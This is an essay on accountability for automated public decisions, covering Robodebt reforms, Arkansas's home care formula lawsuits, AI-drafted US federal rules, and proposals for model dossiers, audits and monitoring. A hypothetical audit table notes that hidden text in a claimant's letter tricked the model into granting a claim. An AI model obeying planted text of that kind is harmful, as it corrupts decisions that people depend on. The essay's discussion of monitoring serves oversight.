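The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended several repairs to particular steps. It said the new tribunal should publish first-tier social security rulings that reach significant legal conclusions or affect policy. Both departments should have systems to identify significant rulings and bring them to senior officials. An agency that automates decisions should explain the process in plain language and let independent experts examine its algorithms and business rules (the instructions the system follows). A new or existing body should be able to audit such systems.

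Another recommendation, which responds to what happened to the Clayton Utz draft, is that an agency that leaves legal advice unfinished should record its reasons within three months. This duty is small but well placed, because someone would have to put their name to the decision not to finish the advice.

In November 2023 the government accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle. It rejected a separate suggestion to repeal the section of the freedom of information law that protects cabinet documents. The proposal that concealed the use of averaging was a cabinet document, so outsiders would still struggle to discover a similar proposal in time.

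The tribunal reforms have gone furthest. The Administrative Review Tribunal had replaced the old tribunal by late 2024. Kyrou described the main changes in a speech while the tribunal's governing law was still before parliament. The tribunal must publish a ruling and its reasons if its president considers that the ruling involves a significant conclusion of law or has significant implications for policy. It can compel a department to attend. A senior panel can hear cases of wider importance, and most members must then take its decisions into account. The president must also report systemic problems to ministers and to the Administrative Review Council, an oversight body that lost its funding in the budget that introduced Robodebt.

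Kyrou accepted that a department could still avoid an awkward ruling by settling on terms that suited the applicant. The president could then alert ministers and ask the Council to investigate, so the issue could still be examined after the case settled. Much depends on the president, who decides which rulings are significant and which cases go to the panel.

An early test concerned a different calculation. Pay periods often straddle two benefit fortnights, and the old wording of the law left unclear which fortnight the income belonged to. In August 2024 a panel of three, including Kyrou, rejected Social Services' preferred reading, under which the department had assigned income to the fortnight in which a person received it if nobody could show when she had earned it. The panel instead used the date she first became legally entitled to the money. Both readings gave the same debt in that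 case, $806.16, so only the panel's reasons could show the department what to change in later cases.

The recipient appealed to the Federal Court. While the appeal was pending, the head of Social Services paused most similar cases, but said that anyone who asked for a decision would get one based on the department's own interpretation. In December 2024 the tribunal's president asked the Council to examine whether an agency should apply the tribunal's reading of a law in later cases (Kyrou, 2024, *Notice of Systemic Issue No 1 of 2024*). He stressed that the department had acted in good faith. It had also stated its position publicly and promised to tell people that their debts might change, a considerable improvement on Robodebt. But nine months earlier he had expected that an agency that did not appeal a senior panel's ruling would in effect have to follow it.

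Social Services told the Commission that its secretary now receives monthly reports on litigation, including tribunal cases. Services Australia, which replaced Human Services, circulates a quarterly newsletter on recent decisions. These measures help with the fourth step, although the scheme continued even after the chief counsel received a summary of Carney's ruling.

Progress on automated decisions has been slower. In 2023 the government committed to a consistent legal framework for them. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) described an investigation of six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, responded with *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (Chaney, 2026), which still called for a legislated framework with mandatory transparency and oversight.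 She introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026.

*Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a page on the parliament-tracking website OPAX, gives a machine-written summary of the bill's main provisions. Agencies would have to assess the risks before automating a decision, and give the people affected notice and a meaningful explanation. A person would have to be able to override high-risk systems. A public register would list the systems, and the Ombudsman could audit them. The summary does not mention opening business rules to experts. That might have been the most useful safeguard against Robodebt, since anyone who understood the benefits law could have seen the error in the formula.

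Giving the audits to the Ombudsman would provide the auditing body the Commission wanted, but in 2017 officials defeated his investigation by withholding and misrepresenting legal advice. An auditor who could inspect a system directly would depend less on officials' honesty. It would also help to put officials under a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman, as the government promised in 2023. Chaney's bill may not pass. OPAX lists five of her earlier bills; four have dropped off parliament's agenda and one is still pending.

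## Arkansas home care: errors that appeared once an algorithm had to be explained

Robodebt's formula was simple enough for an outsider to check. In Arkansas, the officials responsible for the state's home care formula could not explain it, and some of its errors emerged only when a lawsuit forced the state to explain how it worked.

The formula set how many hours of help elderly and disabled people could receive at home. Aides get them out of bed, wash and feed them, and turn them to prevent bedsores. Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, pays for this through ARChoices, a scheme run by the Arkansas Department of Human Services.

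### How the formula set people's hours

Until 2013 a nurse visited each applicant, asked roughly 30 questions and decided how many hours of care to give, according to *ARChoices*, a 2017 fact pack from Legal Aid of Arkansas, the nonprofit that brought the lawsuits. The department then introduced a questionnaire of more than 280 questions, but nurses still set the hours. In January 2016 the department gave that decision to software, though nurses kept asking the questions. The software used a method called Resource Utilization Groups to put each person into one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours.

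The software worked like a flowchart and used only about 60 of the answers. These included diagnoses, treatments and scores for how much help a person needed with everyday tasks, from 0 for independent to 6 for totally dependent. On a handful of items, a person could lose dozens of hours of care a month if a nurse chose 3 ("limited assistance") instead of 4 ("extensive assistance").

State officials argued that nurses' decisions had been open to favouritism, but recipients replied that there was little evidence of it. The Arkansas Department of Human Services also points out that federal Medicaid officials approved ARChoices on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool to allocate hours.

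Ethel Jacobs, who had Alzheimer's disease, went from 46 hours of home care a week to 35. Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 to 32, as Davis reported in *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*. The department did not regularly count such cuts. When it counted them in May 2016, it found that 47% of recipients, about 4,000 people, had lost hours.

Arkansas released no figures on the size of the cuts or on who had gained. Most of the roughly 100 people who went to Legal Aid in the first year or so had been getting at least 40 hours of care a week and had lost between 20 and 60% of them. People with large losses are most likely to seek a lawyer, so this doesn't show what a typical recipient lost. But the most disabled people probably lost the most, because nurses had been able to award up to 48 hours in one of the two earlier programmes and 56 in the other, while the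 formula held most people below 40.

### What recipients could dispute

After an assessment, the department sent each recipient a notice of her hours of care and an 18-page report of her answers. Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who led the cases, says nurses told his clients that the computer had made the decision. A recipient could check whether the nurse had recorded her answers correctly, but she could not see how they determined her hours, so the notice was little more useful to her than a citation of the rule.

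Appeals had the same limit. A lawyer for another advocacy group told legislators that people could win only by showing that the notice was inadequate or that a nurse had recorded an answer wrongly. He said patients had lost even after doctors testified that they would probably die without more hours. At the same hearing, which the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported in September 2018, a legislator said he had seen figures showing that 281 people had appealed in two years and nine had won. Appealing was also risky, because anyone who kept their old hours during an appeal and then lost owed the department for the care.

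Before 2016, Legal Aid had received no complaints about care hours. By September 2018, about 175 people had contacted it. The lawyers could tell from the complaints that something had changed, but not whether the formula was harsh by design or the software was applying it wrongly.

### What came out in federal court

Legal Aid sued the department's director in May 2016 on behalf of Jacobs and Ledgerwood. It argued that the state had to base its decisions on standards people could find out and explain the cuts in its notices. The case nearly ended before anyone had examined the formula. Ledgerwood won his administrative appeal in June because his notice was inadequate, so he no longer had a claim. Jacobs's son dropped her appeal to keep the lawsuit alive. The judge, D. P. Marshall, then barred the department from cutting her hours while the case was pending but let it keep using the assessment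 tool, according to the docket in Justia's *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016).

The lawyers had about four months to prepare and questioned officials under oath. The head of the division that ran ARChoices and senior members of his staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm, could not explain it and knew of nobody in the department who could.

At the trial in October, Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who had led the method's development, testified about how it worked. De Liban asked whether he could work out a person's group himself from her assessment. Fries did so for Jacobs, and the department's software had given a different result. After a break, a lawyer for the state told the court that there had been a mistake and that the department would restore Jacobs's hours.

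The outside company that the department hired to supply the software had used a version of the method that ignored diabetes problems. Fries later reported to the state that this had disadvantaged about 19% of recipients, which would be roughly 1,500 people. The company had also coded cerebral palsy wrongly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few. The Markup (2020) reports that advocates discovered both problems only because of the lawsuit. The AI Now Institute's *Litigating Algorithms* (2018) adds that finding them required a careful examination of the code and its technical documents.

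The company's president admitted that the cerebral palsy fault was an error. Whether the diabetes omission was one is more debatable. New York used the same version, and Fries thought the choice between the two versions was close, though his report judged the other slightly better for Arkansas. But the state's own lawyer had called the result a mistake, so the department apparently had not meant to use that version. The department's stated reason for Jacobs's hours was that the formula had put her in a certain group, but a different formula had actually set them.

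De Liban also collected results he considered absurd. One assessor recorded that a man had no foot problems because he had no feet. De Liban believed that catching pneumonia could move a person into a group with fewer hours of care, which Fries denied. These complaints concern what the questionnaire asks and how the method weighs the answers, so better code would not have settled them.

To find the diabetes omission, someone had to apply the rule without the software and compare the results. Jacobs's family could not have found it by checking her answers. One case was then enough to reveal a fault affecting many people. It helped that the algorithm was only 16 pages long. Nobody could work through a large language model by hand during a break in a trial, so a similar check on an AI-run office would require a written rule that an expert could apply separately.

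Finding the faults was expensive. Legal Aid asked the court for $151,560 in fees, for about 758 hours of work at $200 an hour, and $8,007 for depositions, in which lawyers question witnesses under oath before trial. Marshall awarded half the fees and all the deposition costs. He noted that the lawyers had needed several depositions to work out complicated facts quickly.

### Better notices, same formula

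In *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016), Judge Marshall of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas ruled for Jacobs on the notices but against her on the claim that the state lacked ascertainable standards. He required a substantial expansion of the notices and left the formula in place. Jacobs died eleven days after the ruling. In the 2017 fee order, *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie*, Marshall called the standards claim "the core of the case".

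The department began sending people lists of the answers that had changed since their last assessment, and resumed cutting hours. Such a list helps someone whose nurse has made a mistake. But if someone gave the same answers as the year before and lost 20 hours because a formula had replaced the nurse's judgement, the list would not explain the cut.

Repairs to the software also came slowly. In December 2017, more than a year after the trial, an official believed that the software still did not count diabetes. In emails about the cerebral palsy fault, officials suggested that people who had not appealed had given up their right to challenge the cuts, though one official eventually argued that it would be right to compensate them. De Liban asked how a recipient could have appealed over a software fault that the department had missed. In *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, his account of the campaign,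 he credits press coverage with forcing the state to fix errors.

### The state case and the legislature

In January 2017 Ledgerwood and six other recipients sued in state court, arguing that the department had not given the public proper notice before adopting the formula. Judge Wendell Griffen temporarily barred the department from using it to cut the seven plaintiffs' hours, which they said had fallen by an average of 43%. In November the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld his order in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. It also held that the plaintiffs did not first have to go through the department's own appeals process, which could not address the formula.

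On 14 May 2018, 28 months after the cuts began, Griffen ruled that the department's public notice had not disclosed the nature and significance of the change. He barred the department from using the formula for anyone in the state until it had adopted the rule properly. The ruling was based on how the department had announced the formula, not on the formula's merits.

The department responded by putting the same formula into an emergency rule, which required neither notice nor public comment. Griffen held the department in contempt, but the state Supreme Court overturned that finding in April 2019. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that one judge, Kemp, thought the department appeared to have "circumvented" the May order.

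Stopping the formula also harmed people. By the end of August 2018, 1,869 new enrollees were waiting for the department to award them any hours, and another 2,411 people were overdue for reassessment. An official told legislators that in "several instances" people had gone into institutions while they waited. Legal Aid wanted nurses to set the hours again, but a federal Medicaid official wrote that her agency would not approve a method based on professional discretion, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette.

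Griffen's ruling brought the formula before legislators, because the department needed them to review a proper rule. In September 2018 two committees heard from recipients and recommended against the rule. One member, Josh Miller, was enrolled in ARChoices and had lost hours. The following week a subcommittee let the rule through anyway, though its chairman, Kim Hammer, said this was "not the system we want" for disabled people in Arkansas, as the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. Griffen then lifted his ban after finding that the department had adopted the rule properly, and the Arkansas Supreme Court later dismissed the department's appeal as moot, according to a summary of the court's decision.

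The courts had twice required better explanations, once to recipients and once to the public, and each time the state could supply them and keep the formula. By the time of the hearing, the department was already planning a replacement. It is hard to say how much credit the lawsuits, the publicity or the legislators deserve, but without Legal Aid's work the legislators would have known much less about what they were approving.

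### A prediction that legislators could check

The new system began in 2019, three years after the first one. *Litigating Algorithms 2019 US Report* (Richardson, Schultz and Southerland, 2019) describes it, largely from De Liban's account. Nurses regained modest discretion over hours, and the state protected some of the most severely disabled people from cuts. The state also replaced the word "algorithm" with "tiering logic", and left that logic out of the public notice for the new rule.

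In December 2018 an official told legislators that anyone eligible for ARChoices before the change would still be eligible afterwards, as the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette later reported. The new assessments then found about 30% of people on the programme ineligible, although the criteria had not changed and, according to De Liban, the recipients' health had not improved. Legislators could see that the prediction had failed without understanding the tiering logic. They ordered a review of the system and its contracts, and several members asked the department to cancel the contracts at two hearings held within months, whereas the legislature had taken more than two years to respond to the first formula.

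Legal Aid went back to court because the department was cutting care before people's appeals were heard. De Liban says his team had warned the state more than 20 times that this was illegal. Three recipients settled in 2023 for $460,000, including legal costs, and the state agreed to improvements for all roughly 11,000 people then enrolled, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Three disabled Arkansans obtain historic settlement and program improvements* (2023).

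### How much care to fund

Even with correct code, the department would still have had to choose how many hours each group received. It admitted in court documents that it had lost the data behind the numbers it chose. An expert could show that Jacobs belonged in a different group, but nobody could check whether the hours for that group were based on what people in it needed or on what the state wanted to spend.

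Code can reveal a spending decision. Richardson and colleagues report that when Oregon suddenly cut disabled people's hours of care, lawyers discovered that the state had written a 30% reduction for everyone into its assessment tool. Oregon had no legal justification for the cut and quickly agreed to restore the hours. In Arkansas, the spending decision was spread over 23 numbers instead of sitting in a single line of code, and even a judge who thought every number was too low would have had no obvious legal standard for raising them.

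In the state's defence, creating ARChoices had allowed it to clear a waiting list of 554 people, and a legislature might reasonably prefer to give more people fewer hours each. But somebody has to make that choice openly, explaining the aims and the rejected options, and the department had instead presented the change as a more objective way to measure need. Hammer asked in 2018 whether the formula was "unfairly punishing" existing recipients to serve more people, and how it had affected state spending.

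The answer to his second question was not obvious. The department estimated that an ARChoices recipient cost a total of $18,170 a year, compared with $50,100 for someone in a nursing home or other institution. Each person the cuts pushed into an institution would therefore cost about $32,000 more a year, which could cancel the savings from many smaller cuts. De Liban knew of two such people. At the hearing, the department gave legislators no figures on how many there were, and it may have had none. The 2023 settlement requires it to track key statistics about the programme.

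## Regulations drafted with AI in the United States, and a proposal to keep them reviewable

In Arkansas, a judge blocked the home care formula because the state had not announced it properly, which gave legislators a chance to question it. US federal agencies must also announce and explain their rules. Some have begun to use AI for parts of that work, including the explanations, and outsiders can seldom tell which rules it was used for.

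### How an agency makes a rule

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency usually publishes a proposed rule and invites anyone interested to send written facts, views or arguments. After considering these comments, it publishes the final rule with a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose. This statement appears in the preamble, which explains the rule and comes before its text. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, reviews significant rules before agencies issue them. People harmed by a rule can then ask a court to set it aside.

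Agencies want information from the comments rather than a vote, and the law generally does not let agencies weigh public opinion, as Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking* explains. Still, *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (Broughel, 2026) cites a GAO survey in which almost all of 52 government offices said that comments had led to at least some substantive changes in final rules.

Much of the preamble's legal importance comes from two Supreme Court decisions. In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), the Court held that courts must judge an agency's action on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. Suppose the benefits office were a US agency and made a rule requiring a hospital letter with every claim, giving fraud as its reason. If the record contained no evidence of fraud, the office's lawyers could not defend the rule in court by arguing that family doctors know too little about back injuries.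 The office could adopt the rule again on that ground, but it would have to say so publicly and answer objections.

*Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) concerns the quality of the reasons. The Supreme Court ruled against a federal agency that had dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars without considering whether to require airbags alone. Ascher and Lewis quote the Court's test in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*. A rule fails if the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend, ignored an important aspect of the problem, contradicted its own evidence, or gave an explanation too implausible to attribute to expertise or a difference of view. An office that demanded hospital letters without asking how long people wait for hospital appointments would probably have ignored an important aspect of the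 problem.

Neither decision requires judges to say whether a rule is wise. Caputo argues that they therefore encourage agencies to build records that will survive review, rather than to decide better. But a convincing record used to take months to produce, and some of the people who did that work had to think about the problem.

### What agencies did in 2025 and 2026

Since 2022, Congress has required agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses. The 2025 inventory has 3,611 entries, 445 of them high-impact, but it does not list the rules those uses affected.

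The boldest known plan came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting team, which wanted AI to help rescind half of all federal regulations by January 2026. The Washington Post obtained the plan in the summer of 2025. According to Ascher and Lewis, the plan allowed 12 minutes for a person to review an AI-written proposal and a hundredth of a second for each public comment. The expected wave of repeals had not appeared by February 2026. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, says that a DOGE associate pitched a deregulation tool called SweetREX to the housing department, but it is unclear whether anyone used it.

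The evidence about the Department of Transportation is better. ProPublica, a news organisation, reported in January 2026 that more than 100 of the department's employees had watched a demonstration of Google's Gemini the month before. The presenter typed in a topic, and Gemini produced something that resembled a proposed rule, though one employee noticed that it seemed to lack the regulatory text. Another recalled the presenter saying that most of what goes into preambles is "word salad" and that Gemini could supply it. The department's general counsel wanted to get from an idea to a draft ready for OIRA in 30 days. "We want good enough," he said, according to notes of a meeting. A member of staff told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft a still unpublished aviation rule.

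The appeal of drafting with AI is speed, since a complex rule can take years. But people have to check the drafts, and the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, since Trump returned to office. Mike Horton, its former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having "a high school intern" write the rules. Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, thought it made sense to try the tools, "with a lot of skepticism".

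Other agencies have used AI to analyze comments on proposed rules. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has a tool that judges whether each commenter supports a proposal, opposes it or is neutral, and the transportation department uses AI to sort comments and detect their tone. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), an environmental journalists' summary of a Bloomberg report, describes both uses. In the Bloomberg report, former federal officials warned that courts might overturn the resulting rules. The Environmental Protection Agency also plans to sort comments with AI and says that people will supervise the work throughout.

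AI has also made comments easier to write. In *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo for Public Citizen, Skerry (2026) reports that Southern California's air pollution authority rejected a plan to phase out gas appliances after receiving more than 20,000 AI-generated comments against it. In an earlier case, New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 internet rule were fabricated. Broughel points out that a detailed, expert comment used to be hard to produce, so it showed that the sender had something at stake and knew the subject. If every comment looks expert, agencies may discount them all, and people who do know the subject will stop writing.

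### Why nobody has challenged an AI-written preamble

The lawsuits so far have been about records. In October 2025 Student Defense (2025), a legal group that represents students, sued the Department of Education for not answering its request for documents on whether the department used AI to analyse public comments. In June 2026 the group sued again, over AI in rulemaking and in handling complaints from student borrowers. Neither lawsuit asks a court to strike down a rule, and no court appears to have decided whether an agency may let AI write its reasons.

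Dooling explains why it is hard to challenge a rule because AI drafted it, in an article abstract that appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026). The article is forthcoming. A litigant must first know that AI drafted the rule, but agencies do not acknowledge using AI in particular rules, and readers may not detect it. Courts also presume that officials have done their work properly unless there is evidence otherwise. The public never knew which official wrote which paragraph, but Dooling thinks this mattered less when people could assume that the agency controlled the writing.

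In *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, Ascher suggests asking agencies whether they used AI in rulemaking. In a comment on a proposed rule about civil servants' job protection, his organisation asked the government's personnel agency whether it had used AI and, if so, which product and prompts it had used, what the product had written and how staff had checked it. Courts already require an agency that relies on a computer model to explain the model's assumptions and methods. Ascher accepts that this duty might not cover every use of AI, but he thinks an agency must at least give a reasoned reply to anyone who comments that the duty applies.

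An agency can disclose its prompts only if it keeps them. In August 2026 the National Archives issued guidance that an agency's use of AI does not automatically create a federal record (Graham 2026, *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*). Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, object that agencies shield their decisions from oversight when they keep no record of their exchanges with AI. A prompt could be better evidence of an agency's actual reason for a rule than the rule's preamble. If an official had typed "find reasons to repeal this rule", a court might conclude that the published reasons were a pretext.

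Ascher and Lewis think the law already requires people to do the deliberating. The Administrative Procedure Act lets agencies act only after "consideration" of the comments, and an appeals court has said that responsibility for policy must stay "with the agency rather than the computer". They doubt that 12 minutes would be enough. They also think AI-written rules might be especially open to challenge under the State Farm test, because models can invent facts and lose track of long documents. That argument will weaken as models improve, but better models will also make it easier to skip the deliberation. A system that reliably produced preambles able to pass the test would let an agency satisfy the court without anyone having considered the problem.

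Chenery still gives the transportation department's lawyers a motive to read what Gemini wrote, because a court will hold the department to the reasons it publishes, even if they are word salad. The department is committed to those reasons even if no official ever held them, just as the insincere promises that Schauer discusses still commit the people who make them.

### Caputo's trap, and the condition for escaping it

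Caputo is more hopeful than most of these critics. He thinks AI could make agencies easier to oversee if the law gave them the right incentives. His argument starts from what he calls the "capability-accountability trap", in which governments need expertise to deal with new technology, but the more expert they become, the less their overseers can follow what they do.

His first example is railways. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 because judges and legislators could not keep up with disputes over freight rates. Judges could not evaluate the commission's economics either, and by 1913 the Supreme Court had settled for checking its evidence and procedures. Something similar happened when agencies began using mass statistics in the 1930s and computer models of pollution in the 1970s. Each time, overseers added procedures without removing the old ones, until the procedures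 themselves became too complicated to follow.

The Supreme Court has recently tried to avoid this problem by moving power to people the public can identify. In 2024 it ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. In June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, it overruled the precedent that let Congress stop the president from firing the heads of independent agencies at will, with an exception for the Federal Reserve. Caputo agrees that agencies have become too hard to understand, but points out that giving a technical question to a judge does not make it less technical.

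Caputo's own solution depends on the cost of oversight growing more slowly than the complexity of government. Suppose that cost is proportional to xᵃ, where x is complexity. If a is 1, overseeing a government four times as complex costs four times as much. If a is 0.5, it costs only twice as much. Caputo thinks AI could bring a below 1 because checking work generally costs less than producing it, and because one audit can cover many decisions. He adds that his proposal fails if audit costs rise in proportion to complexity.

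### One update at the benefits office

Suppose again that the benefits office is a US agency, and that in its third year the provider offers a new version of the model. Before switching, the office runs both versions on the same 1,000 past claims. The old version grants 540 and the new one 480. The new version refuses 70 claims that the old one granted, and grants 10 that the old one refused. Of the 70 newly refused claims, 55 came with only a family doctor's letter.

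Caputo would require the office to put this in a Model and System Dossier, a file on the AI system that becomes part of the official record. He lists nine parts and would ask for more detail where the stakes are higher. The entries below are invented.

| Part of the Dossier | What the office might file |
|---|---|
| System and role | The model decides every claim. Staff read only the cases that claimants contest. |
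| Data | The system uses past decisions as a guide, including refusals that nobody checked. |
| Performance | Grants fall from 54% to 48%. Rural claimants account for 40 of the 70 new refusals. |
| Stress tests | The new version copes with missing pages, but hidden text in one letter tricked it into granting a claim. |
| Monitoring | Staff rerun the 1,000 claims every month and investigate if grants move by 5 points. |
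| Explanations | Each letter cites the evidence. In 8 of 100 test cases, removing that evidence did not change the result. |
| Change log | The date, the two versions and the reason for switching. |
| Responsible people | The official who approved the switch and can reverse it. |
| Supplier's terms | The provider gives three months' notice, keeps the old version running for a year and lets auditors test both. |

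Most of this file is useful only if the office can get the item in the last row. The office could not run the comparison if the provider replaced the old version overnight, and Facchini found that a provider may promise no notice. Caputo recommends that agencies write audit rights into their contracts and make sure they can switch suppliers. He thinks the government may need to build its own systems for core functions.

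The Dossier records the update, and a second rule, which Caputo calls the material-model-change trigger, determines whether the office has to tell anyone. An update is material if it significantly alters results, the factors behind them, or which groups win and lose. A change in the system's basic design may also count. If the office had set a threshold of five percentage points beforehand, the six-point fall would exceed it. The new weight on hospital letters might count even if the grant rate had not moved, because claimants would need different evidence. For a material update, the office would have to update the Dossier, give notice and explain the effect it expected. The warehouse worker would then have time to get her hospital letter, and a legislator could object while the old version was still in use.

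This addresses the danger, which Abiri takes from the legal scholars Calo and Citron, that agencies will make rules by revising a model instead of asking for public comment. It also creates an event that can trigger procedures, which a slow change of interpretation never did. But the office has to measure changes from a fixed starting point. If it compared each version only with the one before, six updates that each lowered the grant rate by three percentage points would take it from 60% to 42% without crossing a five-point threshold. And if the system tightened its interpretation by following its own past decisions, there might be no update, so only the monthly rerun could reveal the change.

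The trigger also faces a legal difficulty because, in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court barred judges from requiring public comment when an agency merely changes its interpretation of a rule. Caputo answers that a material update changes the standard the agency applies, so the agency has in effect amended its rule. The benefits office could reply that it had only reinterpreted "substantially limits". Congress could settle this by writing the trigger into law.

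### What a court would do with the audit

If the worker sued, a court would have to decide how far to trust the system. Caputo proposes "deference to audit", under which judges would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency had kept its Dossier, tested and monitored the system, and got independent confirmation that the system met the standards. Courts would be more sceptical of an agency that had not done this. He prefers this to making the agency explain its AI's decisions in the traditional way, because such explanations would show only that the agency could give a plausible account of the decisions.

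To win, the worker would need to identify a specific flaw, not just argue that AI is unreliable in general. The Dossier would help her find one, since it shows that the update mainly affected people with only a family doctor's letter. She could also argue that "substantially limits" does not require a hospital letter, which is a question of law that judges now decide for themselves. An audit could show that the system applied its reading consistently, but not that the statute allowed that reading.

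The proposal's success would depend largely on the auditors. Caputo suggests audit units inside agencies, outside checks by the GAO and inspectors general, and a central body to review the systems with the greatest impact. Outside checks can fail, as in Robodebt, where the Ombudsman's report relied on the department's own assurances. A court that deferred to such an audit would have protected the scheme, so auditors need to run the system themselves.

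If the worker won, the court's order could do more than a remand does in the Social Security appeals, because correcting the office's system changes every later decision, while correcting one human judge seldom changes what other judges do. Past decisions are harder to correct, because cancelling all of them could leave people in limbo, as happened when Arkansas had to stop using its formula. Caputo would often leave decisions in force while the agency repaired the fault, but he accepts that a court might have to cancel them if the system had systematically refused eligible people.

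### Helping Congress question the record

Legislators could act before any claimant sued, but they have small staffs and hundreds of subjects to follow. Caputo proposes a system that would hold the record of every major rule and answer questions about it in ordinary language. A member's staff could ask what assumptions a cost estimate depends on, which alternatives the agency considered, or which words in the statute it interpreted in a new way. The system could also alert members to changes in areas they care about. Congress's support bodies, such as the Government Accountability Office and the Congressional Research Service, could run it.

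For the benefits office, the most useful question might be what would reverse its conclusion. Suppose the office defends the update as a saving. It decides 100,000 claims a year, so the new version would make about 6,000 fewer awards. At $5,000 each, that saves $30 million. Now suppose that a share s of those 6,000 people really cannot work, and that refusing such a person does harm worth h dollars. The harm exceeds the saving when

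6,000 × s × h > 30,000,000, or s > 5,000 / h

If h is $20,000, the update does more harm than good when more than a quarter of the newly refused people cannot work. If h is $10,000, the threshold is half. The office could estimate this share, s, by following up the people it refused. No data could settle the value of h, and a legislator who saw the formula would know to debate it.

Such a tool makes it easier for legislators to enquire, which in Aghion and Tirole's model would give them more real authority. But it does not give them a reason to enquire. Caputo says that AI cannot compel members to oversee an agency they would rather blame. The tool also would not help a majority that understood the problem but faced a veto.

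### Whether checking is cheaper than writing

Caputo's own example of excess procedure is the air-quality rule that drew 700,000 comments, and he admits that it is odd to then propose more procedure. Companies that want to delay a rule already search its record for defects, and a nine-part Dossier would give them more to search.

Caputo and Skerry disagree on the most important question here. Caputo assumes that checking is generally cheaper than producing, while Skerry thinks that properly checking an AI-written record, including looking for what it omits, would probably take longer than having experts write it. Each seems to be right about a different kind of work. Rerunning 1,000 old claims is cheap, and the result applies to every claim the office decides. If the audit costs $2 million, that is $20 for each of a year's 100,000 claims. A preamble is harder to check because the text doesn't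 show which studies are missing, and State Farm is largely about what an agency failed to consider. An agency could reuse its audit of a drafting system for several rules, but it would still have to look for the gaps in each one.

Caputo also proposes using AI to group the 700,000 comments by issue, so that the agency could answer each objection once. Form letters would count as a sign of public interest but not as separate evidence. This would probably save a great deal of work, though the agency might miss the one comment that described an unusual problem. According to Ascher and Lewis, a court has warned that relying on "severely skewed" staff summaries may breach the duty to consider comments.

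Broughel's deeper objection is that better tools leave officials' incentives unchanged. He argues that the process the public sees is largely a formality and that agencies mostly make their decisions outside it, so AI may just produce better-looking justifications. In a note published with the essay, Caputo summarizes this as a warning that agencies might use AI to create "scrutability theater" while working much as before. Caputo replies that Congress, courts and the public could use AI to oversee agencies directly, which might create the missing incentives, but he concedes that legal reforms are probably necessary too.

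Broughel's objection is stronger for rules than for benefit claims. An auditor can test the benefits office's system without relying on the office's account of it. But when officials choose a policy and then have AI write the preamble, no comparable test can show why they chose it. An audit could find that the drafting system worked perfectly and still not reveal the officials' reasons.

### AI reading AI, and choices that look technical

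If AI writes the record and AI reads it for Congress, people may come to depend on systems they cannot check. According to ProPublica, a transportation official told a conference in January 2026 that people would eventually fall back to monitoring "AI-to-AI interactions". Caputo accepts that reviewers tend to agree with a machine even when their job is to question it. He would audit their work at random, watch for reviewers who never disagree or who approve cases faster than they could read them, and require reviewers to explain in writing why they agree with the machine in the most serious cases. He also observes that without AI review, there would often be no review at all.

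That is a fair reply as long as the two systems make different mistakes. If two readers each miss 10% of faults independently, both will miss only 1%. If the office and Congress rent the same model, both might miss the same 10%, and Congress would take their agreement as reassurance. Congress could reduce this risk by using a different provider than the office and by planting faults in test records to see whether its system finds them. It should also avoid relying on an agency's own explanatory chatbot, which Caputo admits an agency could design to favour its proposal.

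Value choices are harder to test for. Skerry argues that people who write rules constantly make moral judgements, such as what clean air is worth, and that AI cannot make these for them. Caputo wants elected institutions to settle such questions. He uses "value laundering" to mean hiding a political choice inside a system that looks neutral. He would require agencies to record how they set each weight and which errors they chose to tolerate.

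This works only if the agency recognises that it has made a choice. The benefits office might sincerely describe its demand for hospital letters as an improvement in accuracy, and an auditor who checked only accuracy might agree. A court that deferred to the audit would then presume the technical side was sound, which could make the choice harder to challenge. The Dossier should therefore state how many people who cannot work the office is prepared to refuse in order to avoid paying one who can, and a legislator should be able to change that number.

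## Shops and teams run by AI agents: what their owners could see and change

Caputo's Dossier is still a proposal, but a few small businesses already let AI agents make nearly all their daily decisions. Their owners can read every message the agents write and change the agents' instructions overnight, which no minister could do with a benefits office. For these owners, three of the five steps take almost no effort: recording reasons, getting them to someone entitled to act, and ordering a change.

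### A shop in an office lunchroom

For about a month in 2025, the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems, let a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes this first phase. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and a tablet for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the messaging service Slack, while Andon Labs' staff did the physical work. It was instructed to "generate profits" and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

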